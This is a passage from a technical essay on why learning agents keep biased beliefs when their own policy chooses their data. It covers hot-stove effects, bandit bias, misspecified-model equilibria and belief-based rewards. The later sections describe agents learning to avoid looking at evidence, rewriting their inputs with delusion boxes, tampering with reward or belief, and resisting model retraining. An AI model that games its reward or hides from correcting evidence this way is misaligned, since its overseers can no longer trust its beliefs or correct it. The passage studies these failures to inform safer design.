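A higher first average leads to more later draws, which makes $w$ smaller, so the covariance is negative for any payoff distribution with some spread. In Denrell's example, the learner draws two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. If the true mean is 0, a first average of +1 shrinks to 1/6 on average, while one of −1 shrinks only to −2/3. With a standard deviation of 1, the final average is −0.14 in expectation and falls below 0 in 59% of cases. The same bias appears when the learner gives recent payoffs more weight, which is roughly what training with a constant step size does. If a low average reduces sampling without stopping it, the bias fades in the long run because the option keeps getting draws.

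These errors can persist wherever a world model's predictions decide whether the policy returns to a situation. Suppose that the box holds a reward of 1 with probability 0.2, and that the agent has an alternative worth 0.1. The agent opens the box five times before choosing between them. About 33% of agents will find the box empty every time ($0.8^5$). For these agents, the best fit is $q=0$, which gives the model zero loss on the five openings and leaves the agent no reason to open the box again. If all the other agents continued until they knew the true probability, the average estimate across all agents would be about 0.13. None of the agents used a derivative of the return to update $q$, and each has the best fit to its own data.

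### Bayesian learners

The agents described so far treat a sample average as the truth, however few draws it rests on. A Bayesian learner instead starts from a prior, a distribution over the values the option might have, and lets small samples move its belief only a little. This removes the bias on average. Denrell's proof is that if the learner could predict which way more evidence would move its belief, it would have moved it already. The expected change is therefore zero whether the learner plans to draw one more payoff or ten, and the beliefs of many learners average out to the mean of the prior.

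Most learners can still end with a belief below the prior mean, even when the average belief equals it. Suppose 100 learners meet different options and share a prior mean of 0. After the first payoffs, 50 hold a belief of −1 and stop, and 50 hold a belief of +1 and continue. Of those who continue, 10 end at −1 and 40 at +1.5, which keeps their average at +1. Now 60 learners hold a negative belief, but the average over all 100 is still 0. The negative beliefs are closer to 0 because they rest on few data. Denrell proves that such a majority of low beliefs arises whenever the prior and the payoffs are normal and the sample size rises with the first belief. In simulations of the rule that takes two draws and then either ten or one, with a prior variance of 1, 53.4% of learners ended with a negative belief when the variance of the payoffs was 1, and 57.7% when it was 5.

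The underestimation Denrell describes is relative to the prior mean. More than half of the learners believe that their option is below average, although only half of them have met such an option. But each learner's own option may lie above or below the prior mean. Compared with the true value of its own option, a learner's estimate in this set-up is as likely to be too low as too high, because its remaining uncertainty is symmetric around its belief. A Bayesian with the right prior is thus much less exposed to the hot stove effect than a learner that takes averages. It avoids the option while remaining justifiably very uncertain about the option's value.

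Dreamer-style world models are closer to the agent that takes the average. Training produces one set of parameters, with no record of how few box openings $q$ is based on.

### Four rules for choosing among options

*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2018) proves a theorem about bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. If the rule for choosing meets two conditions, the expected sample mean of every option, after any number of rounds, is at most its true mean. The first condition, Exploit, is that if the rule picks an option with a given sample mean, it would also have picked that option with a higher one, other things equal. The second, independence of irrelevant options, is that the payoffs of an option the rule doesn't pick don't affect which of the others it picks. The expected sample mean equals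 the true mean only if the number of draws from the option doesn't depend on the payoffs it gave. With two options, Exploit alone is enough for the theorem to hold.

Four common rules satisfy the conditions:

- *Greedy* always picks the option with the highest sample mean.
- *Epsilon-greedy* does the same but picks at random in a fraction ε of rounds.
- *Upper confidence bound* rules (UCB) add a bonus to each sample mean, which is larger for options with fewer draws. Nie and colleagues used a version called lil' UCB.
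- *Thompson sampling* keeps a Bayesian belief about each option, draws one plausible value from each belief, and picks the option with the highest draw.

The bias can appear after a single choice. For example, two options each pay 1 or 0 with equal probability. Each is drawn once, and the third draw goes to the one that paid more, or to the first option if they tie. The first option then has an expected sample mean of about 0.44, although its true mean is 0.5. For longer runs, Nie and colleagues simulated normally distributed payoffs with a standard deviation of 1. The true means were 1 and 0.75 with two options, and ranged from 1 down to 0.25 with five.

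| Bias of the sample means | Greedy | Epsilon-greedy (ε = 0.1) | lil' UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 options, 8 rounds | −0.29 | −0.25 | −0.26 |
| 2 options, 16 rounds | −0.32 | −0.25 | −0.29 |
| 5 options, 20 rounds | −0.35 | −0.31 | −0.32 |
| 5 options, 40 rounds | −0.37 | −0.27 | −0.35 |

These biases are as large as the real difference between the two best options. They last under greedy choice, where the bias was still about −0.2 with two options and −0.21 with five after 1,000 rounds. Nie and colleagues explain that greedy choice soon stops sampling the worse options, and sometimes gets stuck on a worse one and stops sampling the best. Epsilon-greedy's bias was essentially zero in long runs. Under lil' UCB, the estimate for the best of three options soon became accurate, but the estimates for the other two could stay too low for hundreds of rounds.

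Nie and colleagues also counted how many of five estimates were too low after 100 rounds under each of the four rules. At least three were too low in 59% of trials under epsilon-greedy, 66% under greedy choice, 67% under Thompson sampling and 74% under lil' UCB. Independent, unbiased estimates would give 50%. A sophisticated exploration rule may therefore still leave most estimates a little low. The bias is largest when one unlucky payoff changes whether the agent tries an option again. An option far below the best would get few further draws even after a lucky payoff, so luck hardly affects how often it is tried.

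### Where the whole loop comes to rest

In a bandit problem each option has its own estimate, whereas a world model uses the same parameters for many states. The model's predictions shape the policy, which in turn produces the model's training data. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, work out where such a loop can settle. A Markov decision process is an environment in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Their agent doesn't know these probabilities and learns using a family of models that may not include the true one.

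A Berk–Nash equilibrium consists of a policy $\pi$ and a distribution $m(s,a)$ over states and actions for which some model parameters $\phi$ meet three conditions:

1. $\pi$ would be optimal if $p_\phi$ were the true environment.
2. $\phi$ is a best fit $\phi^*(m)$, with $m$ in place of the training distribution $D$.
3. $m$ gives the long-run frequencies of states and actions when the agent follows $\pi$ in the real environment.

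If several $\phi$ fit equally well, the agent may spread its belief over them. Esponda and Pouzo first defined the equilibrium for settings in which actions don't change the state. For Markov decision processes, they prove that at least one equilibrium exists when there are finitely many states and actions. *On Existence of Berk-Nash Equilibria in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Anderson, Duanmu and colleagues, 2023) extends the proof to continuous and unbounded state spaces. Neither result guarantees that a learning agent will reach an equilibrium, since its behaviour may never settle. If the agent has a replay buffer, the training distribution must also come to match $m$, which happens under uniform sampling once old data no longer matter.

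The straight line fitted to $y=x^2$ gives a small example. Let the agent work either in $[0,1]$ or in $[1,2]$, and let its reward be $y$ minus a penalty $c$ for working in $[1,2]$. Moving from $[0,1]$ to $[1,2]$ raises the average of $y$ by 2, from 1/3 to 7/3. The line fitted on $[0,1]$ predicts an average of 4/3 in $[1,2]$, so an agent using that line expects the average to rise by only 1. The line fitted on $[1,2]$ predicts an average of −2/3 in $[0,1]$, so an agent using that line expects the average to fall by 3 if it moves back. For any penalty between 1 and 3, both policies are therefore equilibria, and where the agent ends up depends on where it began. At $c=1.5$, an agent that starts in $[0,1]$ stays there, though moving would increase its average reward by 0.5. At $c=2.5$, an agent that starts in $[1,2]$ stays there, though moving to $[0,1]$ would also increase its average reward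 by 0.5. Each agent's prediction for the interval it avoids is too low by 1, even with unlimited data from the interval where it works.

If the curve is instead $y=-x^2$, and a bonus between 1 and 3 for working in $[1,2]$ replaces the cost, all the errors change sign. Each line now makes the other interval look better than it is, so the agent leaves whichever interval it is in and can settle only on a mixture of both. The fitting procedure produces errors of the same size in both cases, but only the pessimistic errors keep the agent where it is.

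### A job-seeker who settles for too little

Esponda and Pouzo give an example in which the policy and the error reinforce each other. A worker accepts or declines wage offers. In bad times employers fire more people and make fewer offers. The worker believes that offers arrive at the same rate $\theta$ in good times and bad, and estimates $\theta$ from experience. She finds out whether an offer arrives only when she is out of work.

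Suppose good and bad times are equally likely in each period. In good times she has a 2% chance of losing a job and a 60% chance of an offer when she needs one. In bad times the figures are 10% and 20%. The average offer rate is 40%, and she sees offers at that rate when she is out of work because she turned down what was available. But she loses jobs mostly in bad times, so in the periods when she loses one, offers arrive only 27% of the time. If a third of her observations come from periods when she lost a job, she will estimate the rate at about 36%.

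A lower estimate makes waiting look less worthwhile, so she accepts lower wages. She then spends less time voluntarily unemployed, so a larger share of her observations comes from periods in which she was fired. That lowers the estimate again. In equilibrium, both $\theta$ and the lowest wage she accepts are too low.

The worker also makes an error that a better estimate of $\theta$ would not fix. She overestimates the chance that someone who takes a job will lose it and find another at once, because she ignores that firings coincide with scarce offers. With the figures above, declining a job raises her chance of a new offer by 38 percentage points, but she estimates 33. She could reduce the error in $\theta$ by declining more offers. Declining all of them would eliminate the bias in $\theta$, but she would never work.

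Esponda and Pouzo's example of a saver shows that equilibrium errors need not be pessimistic. The saver invests more in periods when her wish to spend is weak, and she assumes that this wish is unrelated to investment returns. If returns are lower in those periods, she underestimates the return on investment and invests too little. If they are higher, she overestimates it and invests too much. Her optimism persists even though she invests all the time, because none of the models she considers allows for a connection between her wish to spend and returns. The hot stove effect produces pessimism because the agent does not go back to an option, whereas a misspecified model can be wrong in either direction even about things the agent does every day.

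Such errors can't make the agent better off in the long run. In *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning*, Ghosh (2025) finds that an agent's steady-state welfare is never higher under a misspecified family of models than under a correct one, and derives an upper bound on the loss.

### Beliefs that no experience contradicts

Suppose next that the model family does contain the truth. The second condition of the equilibrium then ensures that the predictions are right wherever $m$ is positive, but it doesn't constrain them where $m$ is zero. An agent may therefore hold a wrong belief about an action, avoid the action for that reason, and never see evidence against the belief. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which beliefs are correct about everything the policy brings about but may be wrong about the rest. The agents that found five empty boxes are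 in this position.

Esponda and Pouzo's examples include two more cases, although those agents are also wrong about other things. A monopolist always charges the low price because it believes that nobody would buy at the high one. A saver invests nothing because she believes that investment has no effect on later income. Neither agent sees evidence against its belief, because it never takes the action that would produce that evidence. If the data instead identify the true model everywhere, even where the policy never goes, then every equilibrium policy would be optimal for an agent that knew the truth. That can happen when the same few parameters govern both familiar and unfamiliar places, as with the law of gravity.

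Even a patient agent may not escape such an error by trying the neglected action to learn from it, because the prospect of learning can lower an action's value. This never happens in problems where actions don't change the state, but Esponda and Pouzo show that it can happen when they do. In their example, a hidden number is 0 or 1, and the agent thinks both equally likely. It can take a safe 2/3, or place a direct bet on either value, worth 1/2. It can also pay 1/3 to enter one of two rooms, where it can take a safe 2/3 or gamble. The gamble in room A pays 3 if the number is 0, and the one in room B pays 3 if it is 1. But the agent enters room A only when the number is 1 and room B only when it is 0, so in fact neither gamble ever pays.

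Suppose later rewards count for 90% as much as immediate ones. An agent that plans with its present belief held fixed values the gamble in either room at 1.5 and the whole venture at $-1/3+0.9\times1.5\approx1.02$, which is more than 2/3. An agent that foresees its own learning knows that it will learn the number in the room, so it plans to take the safe payment there. It values the venture at $-1/3+0.9\times2/3\approx0.27$ and stays at home. Esponda and Pouzo define the value of experimentation as what the second agent expects from the next period minus what the first expects, which here is $2/3-1.5\approx-0.83$. The value is negative because the first agent counts on a payoff that it could never receive, not because knowledge makes an agent poorer.

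The agent that foresees its learning may take the safe payment forever, but if the agent is patient, no Berk–Nash equilibrium of the example includes that payment. For patient agents, the equilibrium covers only resting points where the agent thinks it has nothing left to learn. This limit matters less for the Dreamer agents, because their policy trains on rollouts from a fixed model, so they resemble the agent with the fixed belief.

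### Avoidance needs no motive

These agents' errors persist even though none of them is trying to protect a belief. The job-seeker would be glad to learn that offers are more common than she thought. She accepts the next job because of the wage, and the effect on her evidence plays no part in her choice. Denrell makes the same point about a firm that hires fewer graduates of a university after a bad experience with one of them. The firm could underrate those graduates for years without any prejudice or motivated reasoning.

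An agent that avoids the box because it expects nothing inside won't object if someone else opens it. But an agent that gets reward for what it believes, like Byrnes's newsreader, who picks stories in order to believe something about socialists, may give up some reward to keep the box shut. Offering to open the box for the agent would therefore show which kind it is.

Avoidance also makes an agent too pessimistic about places it has given up on, whereas wishful thinking would make it too optimistic. The direction of the error depends on what the policy is rewarded for. A robot rewarded for finding faulty pumps will stop checking pumps that showed no faults early on, and on average it will rate those pumps as more reliable than they are. This is the same pessimism in terms of the robot's reward, because the robot expects too few faults, though an outsider might call it complacency.

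The option that looks best usually looks better than it is, an effect that statisticians call the winner's curse. If an agent draws once from each of ten options that are all worth 0, with a standard deviation of 1, the highest draw will average about 1.5. Nie and colleagues explain how this fits with estimates that are too low on average. The current favourite is probably overrated, but the favourite varies from run to run, and the estimate of each particular option is too low when averaged over runs. For an agent with a world model, the winner's curse affects the plans that it is about to carry out. Carrying them out soon corrects the overestimate, but the agent gets no new data about the options it has dropped, so its errors about those persist.

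The prediction that these errors will be pessimistic holds only on average. An error about an action the agent avoids persists as long as the action still looks worse than what the agent currently does, so an overestimate can persist too. Suppose jumping down the stairs is worth −5 to a household robot, its model estimates −1, and staying put is worth 0. The robot will never jump, so it will never discover the error. The error does no harm while the reward stays the same, but it may become harmful when a new task makes the stairs attractive.

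### When exploration removes the error

If the model family contains the true model and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, the bias goes to zero. Esponda and Pouzo turn this into a test of equilibria by requiring the agent to take every action with at least some small probability, then letting that minimum shrink towards zero. Equilibria that pass the test exist if the agent can get from any state to any other, and if all the models that fit its data equally well agree about the situations it meets. The test rules out the equilibrium in which the monopolist never tries the high price and the one in which the saver never invests.

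The small probability of exploring can decline during a run, but not too fast. An agent that explores with probability $1/t$ in round $t$ never stops exploring, though it makes only about 7 exploratory choices in the first 1,000 rounds. If the probability is $1/t^2$, the agent makes fewer than 2 exploratory choices on average, however long the run lasts, and can stay wrong permanently.

Even a constant exploration rate may achieve little within a real training run. With two options and ε = 0.1, epsilon-greedy tries the option it rates lower in about 5% of rounds, or 50 times in 1,000. If the payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, those 50 draws estimate the option's mean payoff with a standard error of 0.14. But in an environment with many states, reaching a neglected place may take a series of unusual actions. If it takes ten in a row and each has a probability of 5%, the agent gets there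 about once in ten trillion attempts. The world model may therefore have no data from that place when training ends, even though the agent would visit every state infinitely often if training never stopped.

UCB rules and Thompson sampling explore options that the agent is unsure about and that might still be the best. This protects the return but leaves larger prediction errors for options that are probably not worth choosing. That is good enough for an agent that keeps its task, but an engineer who wants to use the world model to predict what would happen if the robot did something unusual needs accurate predictions for those options too.

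With a misspecified family, exploration shifts the error without removing it. If the agent with the straight line spends 10% of its time in the interval it would otherwise avoid, the gain it expects from working in $[1,2]$ rises from 1 to about 1.6 when it works mostly in $[0,1]$, and falls from 3 to about 2.4 when it works mostly in $[1,2]$. The range of costs for which it can get stuck in the wrong interval therefore narrows from between 1 and 3 to between about 1.6 and 2.4. Within that range, the agent can explore forever at the same rate without changing where it mostly works.

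## Rewards computed from the agent's own beliefs

In the examples so far, the environment supplied the reward, which depended on whether a box held something. But designers often care about things that no sensor reports directly, such as whether a whole room is clean. They can then compute the reward from the world model's estimate. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* notes that a substitution of this kind preserves expected utility, but not regret (how far the agent falls short of one that knew the true environment from the start). That is reassuring if the estimate is right, but an agent that gathers its own data also influences the estimate, and therefore its own reward.

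### To look or not to look

Suppose a cleaning robot's reward is $b$, the probability its world model assigns to the room being clean. For a certain kind of room, the model assigns $b=0.8$, but only 30% of these rooms are clean. Before receiving its reward, the robot can use a camera that shows for certain whether the room is clean. If it doesn't look, its reward is 0.8. Looking changes $b$, and therefore the reward, to 1 if the room is clean and 0 if it isn't.

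By the robot's own model, looking is worth $0.8\times1+0.2\times0=0.8$, the same as not looking. The two are equal for any observation $o$, however informative, because

$$\sum_o P(o)\,P(\text{clean}\mid o)=\sum_o P(\text{clean},o)=P(\text{clean}).$$

The expected posterior equals the prior, a rule often called conservation of expected evidence. A robot that plans with its model therefore has no reason to look or to avoid looking, as long as looking carries no penalty. Denrell's proof that Bayesian beliefs do not drift on average uses the same rule.

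In real rooms, looking brings a reward of 1 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.3. Not looking yields 0.8, the model's probability that the room is clean, so a policy trained on the rewards it actually receives will learn not to look. If the model's probability were 0.3 and 80% of the rooms were clean, looking would yield more on average than not looking, and the policy would learn to look.

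A less reliable camera weakens the effect. Let $p$ be the true frequency of clean rooms, and let $E_1$ and $E_0$ be the average belief after looking at a clean room and at a dirty one. The model expects $bE_1+(1-b)E_0=b$ from looking, while the real average is $pE_1+(1-p)E_0$. The real gain from looking is the difference:

$$(p-b)(E_1-E_0).$$

With the perfect camera, $E_1-E_0=1$. With a camera that is right 90% of the time, the difference is about 0.53, so looking lowers the overconfident robot's expected reward by 0.27 instead of 0.5. Whether looking raises or lowers the expected reward depends only on whether the belief is too low or too high, as long as looking at a clean room leads, on average, to a higher belief than looking at a dirty one.

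So the agent avoids evidence when its estimate is too high and seeks it when its estimate is too low. This is the reverse of the hot stove effect, because here a high estimate is rewarding in itself, and gathering evidence could lower it.

The protected error also makes the robot worse at its job. Suppose cleaning raises the probability of a clean room to 0.95. The overconfident robot gains only 0.15 in reward by cleaning, though the real probability rises by 0.65. If the energy used in cleaning reduces the reward by 0.2, the robot won't clean the room, while one with the correct belief would.

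### How the error survives the model's training

The policy has to look a few times to learn that looking brings little reward, and each look also trains the world model. Suppose each look moves $b$ a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the result. After $n$ looks, the average remaining error is $0.5(1-\alpha)^n$. If the policy stops looking after 20 looks and $\alpha$ is 1%, the belief is still about 0.71. If $\alpha$ is 10%, the belief has fallen to about 0.36, and little of the error remains for the policy to preserve. For much of the error to persist, the policy must learn faster than the model, or the error must have a source that looking doesn't remove. If $b$ were the average result of all the robot's looks, looking would appear to yield exactly $b$, and the policy would have no difference to exploit.

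A misspecified model provides such a source. Suppose the kitchen is clean 30% of the time and the bedroom 90%, and the robot visits them equally often. The policy can tell the rooms apart, but the model has only one probability, $b$, for both. If the robot always looks, the best fit is $b=0.6$. Looking then yields 0.3 on average in the kitchen and 0.9 in the bedroom, while not looking yields 0.6 in either room. The policy stops looking in the kitchen, so the training data come mostly from the bedroom and $b$ rises.

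When the robot explores a little, looking on 5% of kitchen visits and 95% of bedroom visits, $b$ settles at 0.87. At that value, looking still increases reward in the bedroom and reduces it in the kitchen, so the robot keeps looking mostly in the bedroom. The opposite pattern can't last, because if the robot looked mostly in the kitchen, $b$ would fall to 0.33 and the policy would learn to look in the bedroom.

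A straight line fitted to a curve could err in either direction, depending on the curve. In this example, the loop moves the belief in the direction that increases reward, and more data of the same kind won't correct it. This doesn't require the policy to plan ahead, and the policy gets no credit for raising $b$ in later visits.

### Real and imagined returns

The Dreamer agents train their policies on imagined rollouts, where the model predicts the result of each look. The model imagines that 80% of the rooms are clean, so looking earns an average reward of 0.8, the same as not looking, and the policy learns neither to look nor to avoid it. If the robot then looks for another reason or at random, the model learns from the result. In this example, rewarding the agent based on its beliefs preserves the model's error only when the policy is trained on the real results of looking.

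This safeguard requires the model to be self-consistent. Conservation of expected evidence holds for beliefs that follow the rules of probability, and a neural network may not follow them exactly. Everitt and Hutter (2018) note this limit on their own results in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, since networks only approximate Bayesian updating. If the robot's network gives 0.8 as the probability of a clean room, but its simulated looks find a clean room in only 75% of cases, the policy can gain 0.05 in imagination by not looking. If the simulated looks find one in 85% of cases, the policy will look whenever it can. This inconsistency within the network is probably smaller than the network's error about the world, but training will still teach the policy to exploit it.

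### Rewards with a threshold

Even a calibrated robot may avoid looking if its reward isn't proportional to its belief. Suppose the robot gets 1 when $b$ is above 0.7 and 0 otherwise, as it might if it had to be 70% sure before declaring a room finished. Let both the belief and the true frequency be 0.8. Without looking, the robot is certain to get 1. If it looks, it gets 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. Looking lowers its expected reward by 0.2 both in reality and in imagination, so training on imagined rollouts doesn't remove the incentive to avoid looking.

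Below the threshold, the robot benefits from evidence. At $b=0.6$ it gets 0 without looking and an average of 0.6 if it looks with a perfect camera. It would get more with a camera that always recognises a clean room but misses the dirt in 64% of dirty ones. This camera reports a clean room with probability $0.6+0.4\times0.64=0.856$, and such a report raises the belief to $0.6/0.856\approx0.701$, just enough to reach the threshold. The expected reward is then 0.856, so the robot prefers the worse camera even though it updates correctly on everything it sees.

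More generally, if the reward is a function $f(b)$, a planner avoids evidence where $f$ is concave (curving downwards) and seeks it where $f$ is convex. With $f(b)=\sqrt b$ and a belief of 0.8, not looking is worth 0.89 and looking is worth 0.8. With $f(b)=b^2$, not looking is worth 0.64 and looking is still worth 0.8. A designer who wants the robot to check its work could therefore use a convex reward, but the robot would then also look when looking served no purpose.

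Another option is to compute the reward from a belief that the agent can't distort. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) describes a method for agents that write down a belief before each action. A simulator computes the exact belief that the evidence supports, and an action earns more reward if a teacher with that belief would be more likely to choose it. This mainly teaches the agent not to answer too early. An equivalent for the cleaning robot would give it a reward of 0.3 for an unseen room, which would remove the advantage of not looking. This approach requires someone to know the right probability, which is easier in a simulator than in a flat.

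### Delusion boxes and belief tampering

Avoiding an observation is a mild way for an agent to influence its own beliefs. A more capable agent might change the evidence or the belief itself. Researchers in agent theory have studied these cases mainly through arguments and proofs about idealised agents.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) introduced the delusion box, which is any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. The real environment produces an observation $o^e_t$, and the agent receives $o_t=d(a_t,o^e_t)$. The agent chooses the function $d$ as part of its action, and at first $d$ returns the observation unchanged. Ring and Orseau considered four agents with unlimited computing power.

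- The reinforcement-learning agent finds its reward among its observations, so it sets that number permanently to the maximum. It does so at the latest when its probability that a delusion box exists exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the reward it expects without using the box. For $\bar r=0.3$ that is about 59%.
- The goal-seeking agent wants a certain sequence of observations, and it feeds itself that sequence if this is quicker than achieving the goal.
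- The prediction-seeking agent gets utility for predicting its next input. It replaces the world with something monotonous.
- The knowledge-seeking agent wants to rule out as many possible environments as it can. Its own fabrications tell it nothing about the environment behind the box, so it doesn't use the box consistently.

The reinforcement-learning agent can falsify its reward and still see everything else. For example, a robot could hold its reward counter at 1 and still keep good records of the dirt. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations to falsify their rewards, and Ring and Orseau describe them as blinding themselves to the real world. The prediction-seeking agent's problem can also arise with world models. If a policy is rewarded for accurate prediction, a stop-gradient doesn't prevent it from making the model's task easier.

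Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" and argue for them, but distinguish them from rigorous theorems. They also assume that the agent has already explored enough to consider the box likely. For an agent that hasn't, the results may hold only much later or not at all.

Bill Hibbard addressed the delusion box by basing utility on the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations. Someone who cares about his dogs wants them to be well, so a picture of contented dogs taped over his glasses wouldn't satisfy him. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* adds that this approach requires an accurate model, but that an agent with an inaccurate one has simpler problems. For example, an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself while drying its hair.

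Hibbard's proposal sounds like the cleaning robot's reward, which went wrong. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) identifies the important detail, which is that its agents choose actions by their *current* beliefs about future states of the world. An action that would only change a *future* belief earns nothing by that standard. Suppose the cleaning robot, with $b=0.8$ and a true frequency of 0.3, can also set its belief to 1 without touching the room.

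| Action | Valued by current belief about the room | Valued by predicted future belief | Average real reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Look | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Set the belief to 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

By the first standard, only cleaning improves matters. Everitt and colleagues conclude that none of the agents they consider has an incentive to tamper with its beliefs. They explain that an agent would have this incentive if it predicted its future mental states and computed rewards from those, which is the second standard. A policy that trains on the robot's real rewards follows the third standard, and it learns both to tamper and not to look. Everitt and colleagues discuss only agents that plan with a model, and note in a footnote that the question may be more subtle for agents without one. Their conclusion therefore doesn't cover a policy that learns from the belief-based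 rewards it actually receives.

An agent can evaluate a reward for the state of the room by averaging the reward over the states it now considers possible. A reward for being "more than 70% sure" depends on the agent's belief rather than on the room, so the agent can evaluate it only by predicting what it will later believe.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the safe design with a grid in which an agent should push diamonds into a goal area. The agent can cover parts of its camera's view with fake diamonds. If the reward counts the diamonds in view, the best policy is to cover the whole view with fakes and go to the goal area. If the reward depends on the agent's belief about the real diamonds, the fakes earn no reward, because a good model represents them as fakes. The reward function must still depend on the right quantity in the model, and a learned model may not clearly distinguish real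 diamonds from fake ones.

In a 2021 revision, Everitt and colleagues also point out that retraining a world model can change how it encodes the same belief. A belief that state 1 has a probability of 90% might be encoded as (0.9, 0.1) in one model and as (0.1, 0.9) in its retrained successor. A fixed reward function would then reward the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresees this may have a reason to keep its world model as it is. That reason disappears if the agent plans as though its current model would remain in use. How the agent plans therefore matters a great deal to a designer who wants the model to keep learning, because an agent can protect its model from change by avoiding the experience that would change it.

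*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes a similar point about an agent that is uncertain which utility function is the right one. The proposed agent considers only actions that keep its beliefs consistent. The analysis uses a condition related to conservation of expected evidence, which is that the expected posterior over utility functions should equal the prior. This condition would stop the cleaning robot from setting its belief to 1, because doing so raises the expected posterior from 0.8 to 1. It would permit both looking and not looking, so the robot could still learn to avoid the camera. The paper also considers a simpler agent that directly maximises its present estimate of utility, and argues that this agent would try to avoid learning so that its later selves would pursue similar aims.

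Accurate beliefs don't always prevent an agent from tampering with its reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that if an agent plans over its belief states, and rewiring the reward guarantees more than any genuine reward, then rewiring is the best action at every belief whenever the agent is able to do it.

These results concern the whole agent, including both its policy and its world model. Everitt and colleagues note that the part that optimises the policy may still have bad incentives towards the model. Policies often find actions that look excellent in the model but fail in reality. Everitt and colleagues suggest that this failure is more benign than reward tampering because it usually makes the agent ineffective, whereas an agent that tampers with its reward may remain capable. Ineffective actions produce data that contradict the model, but a robot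 that has learned not to look does not receive that data.

### People who avoid checking

In *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander proposes that people have something like the robot's habit. Seeing a lion is unpleasant, so if the visual cortex learned from pleasure and displeasure, it would learn not to recognise lions. Alexander concludes, much as Byrnes does, that such learning shapes behaviour but not perception. But turning one's head to check whether a yellowish blob is a lion is also behaviour, as is opening the budgeting program when one suspects that the taxes are overdue, so such learning can discourage both.

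Alexander suggests that because thinking about taxes or politics is new in evolutionary terms, it may run partly on brain areas that reward can train. If reward could train these areas fully, people could convince themselves that they had paid their taxes and keep believing it even after the tax office wrote to them. If the areas were only "5% reinforceable", that might still be enough to teach a person not to check. Alexander labels the idea speculative, and it rests on how learning ought to work, not on experiments.

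One good objection in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning* comes from a commenter called Fox, who points out that reinforcement learning compares actions given the current situation. If there is a lion, running away is better than staying, so recognising lions is worth learning. When the situation is uncertain, the learner can use its belief about the situation instead, but only if that belief is Bayesian. This agrees with the robot example, where the trouble comes from the difference between $b$ and $p$. Fox suspects that people who leave tax letters unopened dislike opening them more than they value the contents, in which case they would be acting sensibly on unfortunate preferences.

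Other commenters argue that ignoring a lion leads to a much worse outcome than seeing it. Like Byrnes, they think it matters how soon the outcome arrives. For a rough calculation using the robot example, suppose that the owner inspects the room later and imposes a penalty $c$ if it is dirty, and that a robot that has looked can always avoid the penalty without losing any reward. Looking loses 0.5 now and saves $0.7c$ later. With DreamerV3's discount, if the inspection comes ten steps later, which is like the lion case, looking is worthwhile once $c$ exceeds about 0.74. If it comes 1,000 steps later, which is more like taxes, $c$ has to exceed about 14.

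Alexander replies with the example of a man who holds Bitcoin until retirement and checks the price every day. A green arrow pleases him and a red one doesn't, and no later event would correct him if he misread them, yet he doesn't begin to see red arrows as green. Delayed punishment therefore can't explain why he still sees the arrows accurately. The example supports the idea of a barrier between reward and perception, but it doesn't show that the man will keep checking the price on bad days.

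Alexander also describes visiting friends while on a diet. He wanted to avoid seeing the brownies on their counter but felt bad about missing them, so he glanced at the edge of the counter, away from where the brownies were likely to be. This is only an anecdote, but he chose the less informative look, as the robot with the threshold does when it prefers the worse camera. Another commenter suggests that evolution made "there might be a lion" more frightening than "there is a lion", so that checking brings relief. This is a convex reward in the terms used above, because it penalises uncertainty and so makes checking worthwhile even when the news is bad.

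Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, offers a computational model of motivated reasoning that places the distortion elsewhere. In this model a person first works out, unconsciously, the correct Bayesian probability of each hypothesis. A second unconscious step then selects the hypothesis that it is most valuable to accept, and this becomes the conscious belief. If $V(A,H)$ is the value of accepting $A$ when $H$ is true, and $O$ is the evidence, the person accepts the $A$ with the highest

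$$V(A)=\sum_H V(A,H)\,P(H\mid O).$$

If a person's evidence gives a 30% probability that the house is clean, and being right is worth 5 and being wrong 2, then accepting "clean" is worth $0.3\times5+0.7\times2=2.9$ and accepting "dirty" is worth 4.1, so the person believes the house is dirty. If believing it is clean also brings comfort worth 1.3, accepting "clean" is worth 4.2 and the person believes that instead. Rigoli uses a bonus of this form to represent people's reluctance to change their minds. A preference for a clean house has no such effect, because the pleasure of living in one adds equally to the value of both beliefs. The model therefore predicts that people will lean towards a hypothesis when wrongly rejecting it would be harmful, but not that they will be optimistic in general.

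The cleaning robot goes wrong because it doesn't collect evidence, whereas Rigoli's reasoner has the evidence and has processed it correctly. In principle, one could tell the two apart by forcing each to look at the evidence. This would correct the robot's belief, but the reasoner might still believe what was convenient.

Rigoli tested the model in simulations and didn't fit it to data, but he reviews experiments by others. Some studies of whether people overestimate the probability of what they want have found optimism, some pessimism and some neither. Fewer studies examine what people believe when one kind of error is worse than another, but Rigoli finds their results more consistent. In a 2009 experiment by Harris and colleagues, participants read about a child picking apples in an orchard where some of the fruit is deadly, and estimated the probability that the child would pick a deadly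 one. They gave higher estimates when the child's father could respond to their judgement by building a fence than when he could do nothing.

Rigoli takes this as some of the best evidence that motives affect beliefs. But participants could also use their estimates to get the fence built, so they may have stated a higher probability than they believed. The experiment also gave them no evidence to seek or avoid, so it doesn't test Alexander's explanation of why people don't check.

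## Measured effects of who collects the data

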